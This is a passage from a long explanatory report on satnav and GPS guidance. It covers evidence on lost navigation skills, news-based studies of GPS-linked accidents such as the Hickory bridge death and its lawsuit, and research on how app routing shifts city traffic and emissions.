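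The figure of −0.18 also combines surveys of people's habits with experiments in which researchers gave some participants a device and tested what they learned about one place, so it isn't an estimate of long-term harm. The wayfinding figure has a similar problem. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the review tested people while they still had the device, so the results mainly concern whether GPS helps people arrive and provide very little evidence of what they can do without it.

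The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. Miola and colleagues rated 11 studies at moderate risk of bias and five at high risk, together 69% of those they assessed. Only one of the 11 experiments in the review reported any measure of how reliable its tests were. The reviewers acknowledge that their checklist, which came from medical research, is an imperfect fit for psychology.

GPS users learned less about their environment in two of the six experiments and more in two others, while the remaining two found no difference. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. In one of the two experiments where GPS users learned more, they could keep using GPS while they estimated directions. In the other, the comparison group asked passers-by for the way, and the GPS users drew more paths on their maps but no more landmarks. GPS users could easily learn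 more than people who follow a stranger's directions and still learn less than people who use a paper map.

The other five studies measured people's use of an aid instead of assigning it, and all five found that heavier users knew less. Four relied on self-reports, and the fifth used an eye tracker to time how long people looked at a GPS-like map. But if poor navigators use GPS more, all of these studies will find a negative association, whatever effect GPS has on them. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets the device.

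One of the six experiments tested prolonged use. Fajnerová and colleagues had people wear smart glasses with built-in navigation for about three hours a week over three months, and found no significant effect on how well they estimated directions or found their way afterwards. This is close to the kind of trial that could settle the question, but Miola and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias, and three hours a week is much less than the five and a half hours a day of the heavier users in Beijing.

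### Which came first

Reverse causation here means that poor navigation leads to heavy use. Suppose a survey today finds that heavy users score 40 out of 100 on a test of unaided navigation and light users score 60. At least three histories could have led to those invented scores:

| What happened | Heavy users, ten years ago and today | Light users, ten years ago and today |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance weakened the skill | 60, then 40 | 60, then 60 |
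| Poor navigators took up guidance | 40, then 40 | 60, then 60 |
| Both | 50, then 40 | 60, then 60 |

A survey that tests people once measures only today's scores, which are the same in every row. To tell the histories apart, researchers also need a test from before the habit formed. Even the first row wouldn't prove that guidance lowered the score, since a move to a strange city or an illness could both increase someone's use of GPS and lower her score. Randomly assigning people to use GPS would address this problem. Miola and colleagues favour the third row, in which weak navigators use GPS more and weaken further, as in the loop in Krakauer's model. Topete and colleagues consider this history possible.

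Researchers sometimes try to address this problem by adjusting for ability. In a 2019 study that Topete and colleagues describe, Toru Ishikawa found that people who had used in-car navigation more took less efficient routes and remembered them less well, even after he adjusted for their sense of direction and mental rotation ability. This counts somewhat against the second row. But the navigation test had only three trials, and neither measure is the same as navigation ability before buying the device.

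Older drivers provide a different check because they learned to find their way before GPS was common. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed and tested 895 UK drivers aged 65 and over, 82% of whom used satnav. More frequent users rated their own sense of orientation lower, but they did no worse on computer tests of orientation and memory. The researchers suggest that GPS use depends more on confidence than on ability. That would also explain why, in the pooled evidence, GPS use is more strongly linked to self-ratings than to test scores.

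As Morrissey and colleagues point out, these drivers may still be relying on skills they formed before the devices arrived, like Bainbridge's first generation of plant supervisors. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring about people who learned to navigate without an app, but offers very little reassurance about people who never had to. The players in the Sea Hero Quest study, who were 26 on average, are more informative about the younger group. But nearly all of them could have used GPS from their teens, so comparing the heavy users with the light ones can't reveal a loss that affects everyone their age.

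Satnav may help people drive more, a benefit that memory tests don't measure. Among drivers in Morrissey and colleagues' study who scored in the lower half on one orientation test, satnav users drove about 6,400 miles a year and non-users about 5,000. An older driver who would otherwise stay at home might reasonably accept some loss of skill in exchange for getting out. Here too, the cause could run the other way, since people who drive more have more reason to use satnav. The drivers signed up for a cohort study, so retesting them could help show the direction of cause in both cases.

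### Drivers who learn a city by heart

If using a skill less weakens it, using it far more should strengthen it. London's trainee taxi drivers are a natural test of this. To get a licence, they spend three or four years memorising about 25,000 streets, a syllabus known as "the Knowledge". Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire followed a group of them for *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (2011). They first scanned 79 trainees and 31 other men, and found that the two groups had similar brains and similar scores on memory tests. Three to four years later, they rescanned the 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who hadn't, and the comparison group.

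Grey matter volume in the back of the hippocampus increased only in the trainees who qualified. The researchers had scans from before the training, so they could rule out that men with a larger hippocampus had simply been more likely to become taxi drivers. Most GPS studies did not test users before the habit formed.

The study still wasn't a randomised trial. The men who qualified had trained for about twice as many hours a week as those who failed, and the two groups may have differed in ways that a scan at the start wouldn't reveal, such as how readily their brains change with practice. Training also had a drawback for the men who qualified, who did worse than the comparison group at recalling a complicated drawing. And growth in the hippocampus after years of extreme practice doesn't imply that it shrinks when people give up an ordinary amount of practice. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that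 long-term GPS use may harm the hippocampus, but they didn't scan anyone's brain.

*Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers*, a 2024 BMJ study by Vishal Patel and colleagues, has revived the idea that navigating protects the brain. It used death certificates from nearly nine million deaths in the United States from 2020 to 2022 to compare 443 occupations. After adjustment for age at death and other characteristics, Alzheimer's accounted for 1.03% of deaths among taxi drivers and 0.91% among ambulance drivers, the two lowest figures of any occupation. The adjusted figure for the whole population was 1.69%. Bus drivers, who follow fixed routes, were close to average at 1.65%, and aircraft pilots were above it at 2.34%. Patel and colleagues took this contrast as a hint that any protection comes from working out routes on the spot.

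Before adjustment, Alzheimer's accounted for 3.88% of all deaths in the data, so most of the raw gap came from differences such as age. Taxi and ambulance drivers died in their sixties on average, before Alzheimer's becomes common, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this. The ambulance figure is based on ten deaths from Alzheimer's. Death certificates also miss many cases.

Reverse causation is also a problem here. *Spatial navigation in preclinical Alzheimer's disease* (2026), a review, describes navigation as one of the first abilities the disease affects. People in its early stages may therefore avoid driving for a living, or give it up, years before diagnosis. That would leave fewer cases among taxi drivers even if navigating gave no protection. The certificates list each person's usual occupation but not how the drivers navigated, so they can't show whether those who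 used satnav fared worse.

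## Recordings of ordinary drives and reports of accidents

Video of ordinary trips can show how people handle an instruction they doubt, and accident reports describe what happens when nobody catches a bad instruction. Tests of memory and sense of direction don't cover the drive itself.

### Everyday trouble

Barry Brown and Eric Laurier studied video of 15 everyday journeys for *The Normal Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS* (2012). They found recurring trouble with destinations, routes, maps and sensors, and the timing and legality of the device's instructions.

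An invented trip of the same kind shows how a driver might deal with all five. A woman sets off to collect a sofa from a retail park. The app directs her left out of her street, but she goes right to avoid a school and ignores two instructions to turn round. On the bypass, the voice announces an exit when she is already in the exit lane. A minute later it tells her to turn left where there is only a field. She glances at the screen, sees that the arrow is on a service road beside the bypass, and carries on. At the next junction the app directs her to turn right where a sign forbids it, so she goes straight on and lets it find another route. It then announces her arrival at the back fence of the retail park, and she drives round until she finds the loading bay.

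This driver treats each instruction as a clue to the route and checks it against the street, much as Suchman's canoeist treats a plan. Brown and Laurier likewise argue that designers should give up the idea of a docile driver who obeys the app. Fifteen journeys can't show how often drivers correct the app, or how often they fail to. Some corrections also require local knowledge, such as knowing about the school, while others require only reading a sign, such as the one banning right turns.

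Markus Hipp and colleagues (2010) compared several devices on the same route and found that none could distinguish a deliberate detour from a mistake. In an ethnographic study, Gilly Leshed and colleagues (2008) described drivers becoming disengaged from their surroundings as they followed the device. That makes corrections less likely, because drivers have to be looking at the street to notice that an instruction doesn't fit it.

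### Hunters on the ice

Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs described a more dangerous setting in *Satellite Culture* (2005), based on fieldwork with Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in Arctic Canada. The hunters cross snow and sea ice, and traditionally find their way by the wind, the stars, landmarks and the shapes of snowdrifts. A handheld GPS receiver gives them their position and a bearing to a saved point. This helps in fog or blowing snow, but the straight line to camp may cross thin ice that an experienced hunter would go around.

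Aporta and Higgs argue that GPS devices have alienated many Inuit hunters from wayfinding skills their people have relied on for thousands of years. Their evidence is ethnographic, so it doesn't measure how much skill anyone lost or whether more hunters died. It does show how much the harm from losing a skill depends on what people can do when the device fails. Unlike a driver whose phone dies, a hunter alone on the ice can't stop and ask someone for directions.

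The hunters' case may also limit how widely we can apply a conclusion from Bainbridge's theory, that guidance should weaken wayfinding but not car handling. Drivers learn to steer on every trip, with or without guidance. But if young hunters learn to judge ice on the same slow trips where they learn to find their way, a device that shortens those trips could weaken both skills.

### 158 incidents in the news

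No authority keeps a count of accidents that involve navigation devices. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues asked police in Minneapolis and Aachen and two American federal safety agencies, and none had one. Their paper, *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), therefore adopts a method from public health, where researchers use news reports to study rare events that nobody records separately, such as collisions between cars and wheelchairs.

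They searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010 and refined their keywords until about 41% of the results were relevant, which gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read every article and removed opinion columns and duplicate reports, leaving 158 stories, each about a different incident. Two coders with degrees in both geography and computer science then classified the incidents. On a shared sample of 40 stories, their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

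| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving a single vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

Forty-four of the incidents were fatal, killing 52 people. Another 23 caused serious injuries, 52 caused property damage or legal trouble, and 39 were mainly inconvenient. One group of skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

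The coders could identify a technical cause in about 120 cases.

| Technical cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road: surface, width and other physical features | 30 |
| Missing or wrong facts about a road: clearance height | 17 |
| Missing or wrong facts about a road: traffic rules, blockages, ferries, borders, private land, bridge limits | 17 |
| Unclear instruction or display | 18 |
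| Unsuitable or poorly explained route preference | 18 |
| Wrong place with a similar name | 8 |
| Address at the wrong spot on the map | 7 |
| Missing or wrong road or other object | 5 |

In over half of these cases, the map was missing some fact about the road or had it wrong. Lin and colleagues attribute over 24% of incidents to the physical features in the top row, but that percentage leaves out the cases with no identifiable cause. The share of all 158 incidents is 19%. Only three incidents involved a temporary blockage. A road that exists but doesn't suit the vehicle, such as a lane too narrow for a lorry, is a more typical failure than the vanished bridge that makes headlines.

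Distraction can kill someone even when the directions are correct. It played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a feature they didn't need for the trip. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, a death that better road data would not have prevented.

### Why the reports give no accident rate

Newspapers favour stories about deaths over minor crashes. Researchers call this newsworthiness bias, and it probably inflates the share of fatal incidents in the collection. Missing reports bias the share in the other direction, because a fatal crash isn't reported as a satnav story when there is no witness or other evidence that a device was involved. Almost all the articles (97%) came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so they provide very little information about roads elsewhere.

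Even a complete list of incidents would not give a risk per trip. If $q$ is the share of incidents that ended up in the collection and $T$ is the number of guided trips over the same period, then

$$\text{incidents per trip} = \frac{158}{q\,T}$$

Nobody knows what share of incidents made it into the collection or how many guided trips people took. If one incident in ten was included and people took 10 billion trips, the rate would be one incident in about 6.3 million trips. If one in 100 was included and people took a billion trips, the rate would be one in about 63,000, a hundred times as high. The reports are equally consistent with both rates.

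The comparison between visitors and locals has the same problem. Where the coders could tell, 78% of the incidents involved someone from outside the area. This doesn't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that visitors run a substantially greater risk, because it doesn't account for how many guided trips visitors make. If they make half of all guided trips, their risk per trip is about 3.5 times that of locals, but if they make 78%, it is the same. Topete and colleagues found that people do report using guidance less in places they know. The coders also couldn't classify 37% of the incidents, and a reporter is more likely to mention that a driver was a stranger when it helps explain the crash.

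Lin and colleagues also compared the crashes in their news collection with a representative sample of American crashes. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the news collection and 15% of the national sample. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42%, against less than 2% nationally. Part of this gap is surely real, because bad routes lead lorries to low bridges. But part may come from reporting, because a lorry stuck under a bridge is easy to connect to satnav, while a driver who looks at the screen and hits the car in front may never mention the device.

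The collection is therefore good evidence of how guidance can fail, but not of how often it does. It also leaves out the accidents that guidance prevents, for example by getting a lost driver off a dark road.

### A collapsed bridge in Hickory

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 when his Jeep fell into Snow Creek in Hickory, North Carolina (Schoenbaum, 2023). He was driving home from his daughter's birthday party at a friend's house. His family says that he had never been to the house before and that Google Maps sent him across a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013.

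The map didn't show that the bridge was gone. According to the family's lawsuit, Paxson had almost no chance of noticing this himself. It was about 11 p.m. and raining, and there were no lights, barriers or warning signs at the bridge. Schoenbaum reports that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge and that the original developer's company had dissolved, so nobody was clearly responsible for putting up a barrier.

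The family alleges that a resident had reported the missing bridge twice through Google Maps' "Suggest an edit" feature, in September and November 2020, and received emails saying that Google was reviewing the reports. In *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), the family's lawyers, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, say that other drivers had narrowly escaped the same fall. WCNC, a local television station, found that the MapQuest app showed a gap in the road where Google Maps didn't.

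The suit also argues that Google should have noticed from its traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. Even on a back road, where a week without traffic proves little, nine years without a crossing would be strong evidence that the bridge was impassable, especially if cars kept driving up to it and turning round.

The family says that Google Maps still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, more than six months after the death. Hiru News reported that the app kept sending traffic over it until a Thursday, apparently 21 September 2023, two days after the family sued. A week after the filing, Gilbert (2023) wrote in *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow* that Google was reviewing the suit. Neither side appears to have announced a verdict or settlement since, so the account of the ignored reports remains the family's allegation.

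### An unfinished bridge in Uttar Pradesh

On 24 November 2024, three men on their way from Noida to a wedding died when their car fell from a partly built bridge into the Ramganga river in northern India. They were following Google Maps, according to Deccan Herald. The Express Tribune reported in *Three killed after Google Maps guides car off unfinished bridge in India* (2024) that flood damage had closed the bridge in 2022 and that the map had never been updated to show the closure.

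Kumar, in *Three killed as Google Maps leads car to unfinished bridge*, reports that the entrance had no barriers or warning sign. A half-built bridge without a barrier looks like an ordinary road until close to its end. It is uncertain how close the driver could have got before seeing the drop. Deccan Herald puts the crash early on Sunday morning, while The Express Tribune puts it at about 2.30 on Saturday afternoon and gives different names for two of the victims. The claim that dense fog hid the gap comes from a social media post quoted in Mothership's *3 men in India navigating with Google Maps die* (2024).

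Police opened a case against four engineers from the state's Public Works Department and an unnamed Google Maps official, which suggests they blamed the missing barrier as well as the map. Google said it was helping the inquiry, according to The Standard's *India probes Google Maps after three deaths* (2024). It is unclear from the early coverage whether anyone had told Google about the bridge before the crash, or when the map changed. The Public Works Department was best placed to tell Google, since a road's owner knows about a closure from the first day.

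### An open road marked as closed

In September 2026, Google Maps made the opposite mistake in Scotland. It showed the A9, the main road north through the Highlands, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers onto a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the traffic paralysed three Perthshire villages for a weekend and that some residents couldn't leave their homes. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems.

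A driver at the turn-off could see cars moving on the A9, but the road might still have been closed 20 miles ahead. Her best check was a source independent of the app, such as the official traffic service or the electronic signs over the road. Once she was on the single-track road, the queue in front of her suggested that something was wrong, but by then it was hard to turn round. Coverage attributes the error to a software fault. It is unclear who reported the error and how Google removed it.

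The Scottish and American errors call for opposite remedies. An operator that acts on the first report of a closure will quickly take a fallen bridge off the map, but it will also divert traffic because of mistakes and pranks. Waiting for confirmation avoids these false closures but keeps real closures off the map for longer. The operator can use different rules for different roads, because wrongly closing a back road delays a few drivers by a few minutes, whereas wrongly closing a trunk road can fill a village with cars. Traffic data could help with both kinds of error, since hundreds of phones moving along the A9 are evidence that it is open.

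Navigation apps need to remove hazard reports once the hazard is gone, because drivers who repeatedly get false warnings have good reason to ignore later ones. Google Maps asks other drivers to confirm a reported hazard and normally lets the report expire if nobody does. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault in October 2026 that kept reports active for hours or even days in some areas, including Chicago.

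### Who pays for bad directions

The Hickory suit rests mainly on negligence, so the family has to show that Google owed Paxson a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his death. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a teaching note on business law, treats Google's duty of care as a question for the jury and also raises the defence of contributory negligence. North Carolina is one of the few American states where a plaintiff who was even slightly negligent can lose the whole claim. The rule doesn't protect a defendant whose conduct was wilful or wanton, which may be one reason the family also alleges such conduct.

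In an earlier case, Lauren Rosenberg sued Google for more than $100,000 after following its walking directions onto a highway without sidewalks in Park City, Utah, where a car hit her. Fortune (2010) openly scorned the claim. A Utah court dismissed the case against Google in 2011, holding that the company owed her no duty. Two differences favour the Paxson family. Rosenberg could see that the road had no sidewalk, while Paxson was driving in the dark. The family also says Google had received specific warnings about this bridge.

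Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) agrees that Google should have responded better to users' reports, but doubts that its conduct amounts to negligence. When a company invites corrections, a plaintiff can later use what it was told against it, so companies might be less willing to collect reports if courts rely heavily on unread ones. Courts would reduce this problem if they penalised companies for failing to act on reports of mortal danger but excused slow responses to trivial ones.

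An American operator could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability as the publishers of other people's content. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, after teenagers died in a crash, parents sued over an app filter that displayed a user's speed. Inside Privacy reports that a federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the parents were challenging the product's design rather than anything Snapchat had published. Sanchez (2026) argues more broadly that Section 230 doesn't bar product liability claims against internet companies. The *Lemmon* ruling doesn't bind North Carolina's courts. A wrong map is also less clearly a design feature than a speed filter is, though a routing system that keeps using a road after repeated warnings looks more like one.

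### Warning signs and fallbacks

The incidents differ in what a driver could have noticed and in what she could have done next.

| Failure | Example | Warning signs | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale map | A missing bridge, or a closure that doesn't exist | A barrier, a neglected surface, road signs that contradict the screen; at night perhaps nothing | Stop and turn back, or check an official traffic source; report the error once parked |
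| Lost or false position | A car on railway tracks beside a road | An arrow that jumps between roads, street names that don't match, a surface that feels wrong | Ignore the next prompt, stop somewhere safe and read the signs |
| Wrong assumption about vehicle or weather | A lorry at a low bridge, a saloon car on a muddy track | Height and weight signs, the end of the tarmac, standing water or snow | Turn back while there is still room and grip; keep to main roads |
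| Ambiguous instruction | Two openings that both fit "turn right" | More than one possible turn, or no-entry signs at the nearest one | Drive past and let the app reroute |

Drivers can use the easiest of these fallbacks only if they realise that they have a choice. In one incident in the collection, a device told a woman at a roundabout to take the first left. The first opening on the left was a freeway exit ramp, and the first legal left turn came after it. The software counted only legal exits and the driver counted every opening, so the instruction was unambiguous under either count. It was dark, and she drove onto the freeway in the wrong direction and died.

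Another driver, also at night, came to a freeway ramp beside a railway line. His device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the tracks. He drove along them for ten kilometres and jumped out before a train destroyed the car. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguous instruction, but they think map matching probably contributed to three other incidents in which people drove along tracks parallel to a road. Map matching considers only roads, so it would have placed these drivers on the parallel road, and the screen would have looked normal. This is a clear example of a silent failure, because a process meant to correct small position errors would have hidden a large one.

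Weather can make a usable road impassable within hours. In the collection, stranding was more common than expected on dirt roads and in bad weather. A British family took an unsealed Australian road as a shortcut and was stuck there for four days because heavy rain had turned it to mud. In July 2026, a car carrying a family to a wedding in Uttar Pradesh left the road in heavy rain and darkness and ended up in a canal, injuring five people, according to the OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal* (2026). This AI-written summary attributes the accident to the navigation but doesn't specify what was wrong with the route, so the rain and darkness may explain the accident as much as the app does.

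### Were the drivers careless?

Onlookers often blame these accidents on careless drivers. One asked why a driver "wouldn’t question driving into a puddle that doesn’t seem to end". Some drivers were careless. Tourists in Australia drove across a beach and into the ocean, and a woman in Belgium heading for a nearby railway station drove to Croatia, passing road signs in several languages. These drivers had plenty of evidence that they were going the wrong way and plenty of time to notice it, so this was overreliance. The driver who killed a cyclist while zooming in on a map was also careless, although a designer had left the zoom function available in a moving car.

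The charge is much weaker at Snow Creek. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the driver brakes plus the distance it needs to brake:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which is reasonable for a wet road, the car needs about 45 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 76 metres from 70 km/h. Dipped headlights reach roughly 50 metres. Even at the lower speed, a driver would have to recognise the gap almost as soon as the light reached it, and a gap is hard to recognise because it reflects nothing. Paxson's speed is disputed. Techdirt suggests the car's position might point to a high speed, while the family's lawyers say he was driving cautiously.

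Between these extremes are drivers who chose a route without enough information to choose well. A Canadian couple selected the "shortest path" option on their device and followed it onto a little-maintained road in rural Nevada. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The couple had the say over their route that Brown and Laurier's drivers wanted, but nothing on the device warned them that one of the options was dangerous. A woman who drove into a swamp similarly said that she didn't know the area and "just thought it was okay".

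Blaming the driver also requires knowing how many people got the same bad instruction and turned back, and those people don't make the news. If one person in 1,000 follows the instruction into a river, she was probably careless, but if half of them do, the design is at fault. In the staged fire, some volunteers followed the robot's directions towards a dark, blocked room, so obeying a guide against visible evidence isn't confined to a few unusually foolish people.

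Lin and colleagues recommend that the software leave out roads until the map includes their surface and clearance height, take account of the vehicle and recent weather, and ask drivers to look around when their position stays slightly off the matched road. According to them, the usual alternative, a general reminder at start-up to pay attention, is known to be ineffective. They didn't test their own proposals, and some would have drawbacks. Leaving out every road without complete data would protect a visitor in a saloon car from a muddy track, but it would also remove the only road to some farms. A narrower rule based on the vehicle and the weather could keep the visitor on tarmac after heavy rain while still giving a farmer's truck directions home.

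## City-wide measurements of routing by apps

A route is quick partly because other drivers aren't on it. When thousands of people follow the same app, each recommendation changes travel times for other drivers. The app can then give every driver a sensible route and still leave the city with more congestion than necessary. A single driver can't observe this effect, so researchers study it with simulated cities and, more rarely, with experiments on real roads.

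### Two roads and 2,000 drivers

Suppose 2,000 people drive from the same suburb to the same city centre each morning. They can take a highway, which takes $10 + n/100$ minutes when $n$ cars use it, or a side road, which always takes 25 minutes. Each driver, or her app, picks the quicker road. Drivers switch to the highway until 1,500 cars use it, when both roads take 25 minutes and nobody can save time by switching. This is user-optimal routing, which gives each driver the quickest available trip.

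System-optimal routing minimises total travel time for all drivers instead. Here the total is

$$T(n) = n\left(10+\frac{n}{100}\right) + 25\,(2000-n)$$

which is lowest when 750 cars take the highway.

| Cars on the highway | Highway (minutes) | Side road (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (user-optimal) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,460 | 24.6 | 25 | 24.7 |
| 750 (system-optimal) | 17.5 | 25 | 22.2 |

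The two answers differ because each extra car slows every other car on the highway by a hundredth of a minute. With 1,500 cars there, each driver adds a total of 15 minutes to the others' trips, but this delay isn't part of her own travel time. A planner can correct for this by including the delay and counting the highway as $10 + n/50$ minutes, which reaches 25 at 750 cars.

The better average is hard to maintain because each of the 1,250 drivers on the side road could save about 7.5 minutes by disobeying. If 100 of them do, they save 6.5 minutes each, but the 750 drivers already on the highway lose a minute each, so the group as a whole is worse off. The drivers who stay on the side road are no slower than under user-optimal routing, but they get none of the benefit. An app could share the benefit by giving everyone the highway three days in eight, which would bring each driver's average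 down to 22.2 minutes, but they would still be tempted to disobey on the other five days.

If half the drivers use the app and the rest choose for themselves, the non-users all take the highway. The app can then help the city most by sending all its users down the side road, so they take 25 minutes while the non-users take 20. That gives users a good reason to delete the app. With fewer than 500 users, the app can't help the city, because non-users fill any space it frees on the highway.

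### Google's ten-city experiment

But the first few drivers to leave a crowded road lose almost no time. In the example, moving 40 of the 2,000 drivers (2%) from the highway to the side road cuts travel time on the highway by 1.6%, and the 40 still take 25 minutes. Google tested something similar on real roads, and its researchers published the experiment in *Nature Cities*. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes it.

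Researchers selected about 100 congested road segments in each of 10 large American cities and increased the penalty for using them in the routing software. This shifted its recommendations toward alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. For six months, each city alternated daily between the modified and the normal software. The change altered the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips.

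The researchers switched whole cities rather than individual trips because drivers affect each other. If the app had diverted a random half of the drivers on the same morning, the other half would also have benefited from the emptier road, and comparing the two groups would have missed much of the effect. Alternating days let the researchers compare the whole city's traffic under each rule. The statistical model estimated effects for each city and hour together, so that estimates for cities and hours with little data could draw on data from the rest.

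Speeds rose by a median of about 2% on the targeted segments, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. On a 15-minute drive, a 2% increase in speed saves about 18 seconds, and a 0.35% increase saves about 3 seconds. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the change could cut emissions by thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year.

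These are short-run effects. Because the schedule changed daily, people who don't use the app had little chance to notice that a bottleneck had eased. A permanent change would give them months to notice and return to that road, as the non-users do in the two-road example, so the lasting gain could be smaller.

Google also had an interest in a good result. Its researchers picked the roads, changed the app and analysed the outcome. Arora and Kreidieh conclude that coordinating a small fraction of trips can "benefit all road users", but an average can't show that everyone benefited. In Atlanta, the modified software moved cars from the central highway onto many roads around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh report that those roads handled the extra traffic well, but speed and fuel figures don't measure how it affected people living beside them. However, at least one collaborator did not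 obviously favour apps. Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley had discussed much less flattering research. Planetizen's *Navigation Apps Might Hurt Traffic Congestion More Than Help* (2018) relayed the finding that apps might help an individual driver while making congestion worse overall.

Arora and Kreidieh don't mention telling drivers or city governments about the test. Smith (2026) makes this the main objection in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. The title's phrase "the long way" is a little unfair, since the alternatives had similar travel times. Altered routes were also infrequent for most drivers. Someone who made two trips a day would have received, on average, at most about seven in six months, though people who regularly drove through the targeted bottlenecks would have received more.

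A driver who asks for directions reasonably assumes that the app is choosing the route that is best for her, but in this test it sometimes chose routes to benefit the city. Telling her about each diversion might have weakened the effect, because some people would have gone back to the highway. A general notice that described the test and let people opt out, without identifying the trips it changed, would avoid most of that problem.

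### Simulated cities at every level of adoption

Google's experiment couldn't show what happens as more people adopt an app, because adoption stayed roughly constant. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, simulates Florence, Milan and Rome at different levels of adoption. The simulated trips match estimates, based on GPS traces from private cars, of how many people drive between each pair of districts in the morning peak. The share of cars following routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom rises from none to all in steps of 10 percentage points. The other cars take roughly the fastest route, with random errors in how long they expect each road to take.

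At low adoption, the cars together used slightly more of the road network than they did with no app. Somewhere between 25% and 50% adoption this reversed, and the cars increasingly converged on the same roads.

| Result in heavy traffic | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in number of road segments used, full adoption against none | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of CO2 emitted on main roads, no adoption | 18% | 10% | 26% |
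| Share of CO2 emitted on main roads, full adoption | 36% | 26% | 34% |

The main roads make up only about 6% of each network. Cornacchia and colleagues attribute the convergence to services giving the same route to everyone who makes the same trip.

The effect on total emissions depended on the city and the service. In Florence, emissions in heavy traffic fell by about 27% at 70–80% adoption, and the benefit shrank after that. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19–22%. Rome gained least. The best level of adoption there ranged from 20% to 70%, depending on the service, and cut emissions by only 3.3% on average. Above certain levels of adoption, four services in Rome increased emissions compared with having no app, by up to 9.1% for Bing and 2.2% for Google Maps. TomTom's eco-friendly routes followed a similar pattern to the others, because a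 route that saves fuel for one car can still be a bad one when thousands take it.

An earlier simulation gave a simpler version of this result. *How routing strategies impact urban emissions* (Cornacchia, Bohm and colleagues, 2022) found that emissions were highest when all cars or no cars followed the app, and lower when about half did and the rest varied their routes at random.

In the later study, when all the cars crossed a simple grid from one corner to another, they converged on fewer streets as adoption rose, but emissions kept falling. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle of the grid, emissions stopped falling as adoption approached 100%. Convergence causes trouble where popular routes meet rather than being harmful in itself, which may be why Google could get a measurable effect by targeting about 100 segments in a whole city.

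A serious limitation of the simulations is that the services chose routes using typical traffic conditions rather than live ones, because Cornacchia and colleagues requested the routes for future times to keep them consistent with the simulated traffic. A real app detects a jam it has helped to cause and starts sending people elsewhere, while the simulated one keeps sending them into it, which probably exaggerates convergence at high adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues think their figures are more likely to understate the effect of recommendations, because cars without the app also run into the traffic that the app creates. Both biases could be present, and the simulations can't show which is larger.

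In the simulations, the savings shrink as routes converge on main roads. Google's experiment supports this mechanism, since real traffic moved faster when Google spread some of those routes out. The simulated and real-world figures don't confirm each other, because the 27% in Florence comes from comparing app users with simulated drivers who make random errors, while Google's 0.5–1% comes from comparing two versions of the same app. The experiment also provides no evidence of a tipping point. On the effect of using an app at all, Cornacchia and colleagues cite a 2021 Google study in Salt Lake City that found savings of 6.5% in travel time and 1.7% in CO2, but they describe the study as impossible to replicate.

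### Traffic in the wrong place

In 2017, apps diverted drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents couldn't get out of their driveways. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 news reports of this kind of harm. The incidents date from 2010 to 2023, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an account by the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the work. Half of the reported traffic disruptions were jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads too small for them. Accidents made up a third of the safety hazards, and the reports also mentioned damaged road surfaces and air pollution.

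Like the 158 accident reports that Lin and colleagues gathered, the collection covers only English-language news and can't be used to calculate a rate. Some of the harm comes from bad data rather than from the routing objective, as with the false closure of the A9 in Scotland. But the app was working as intended in Leonia, where the side streets were quicker, at least for the first few cars.

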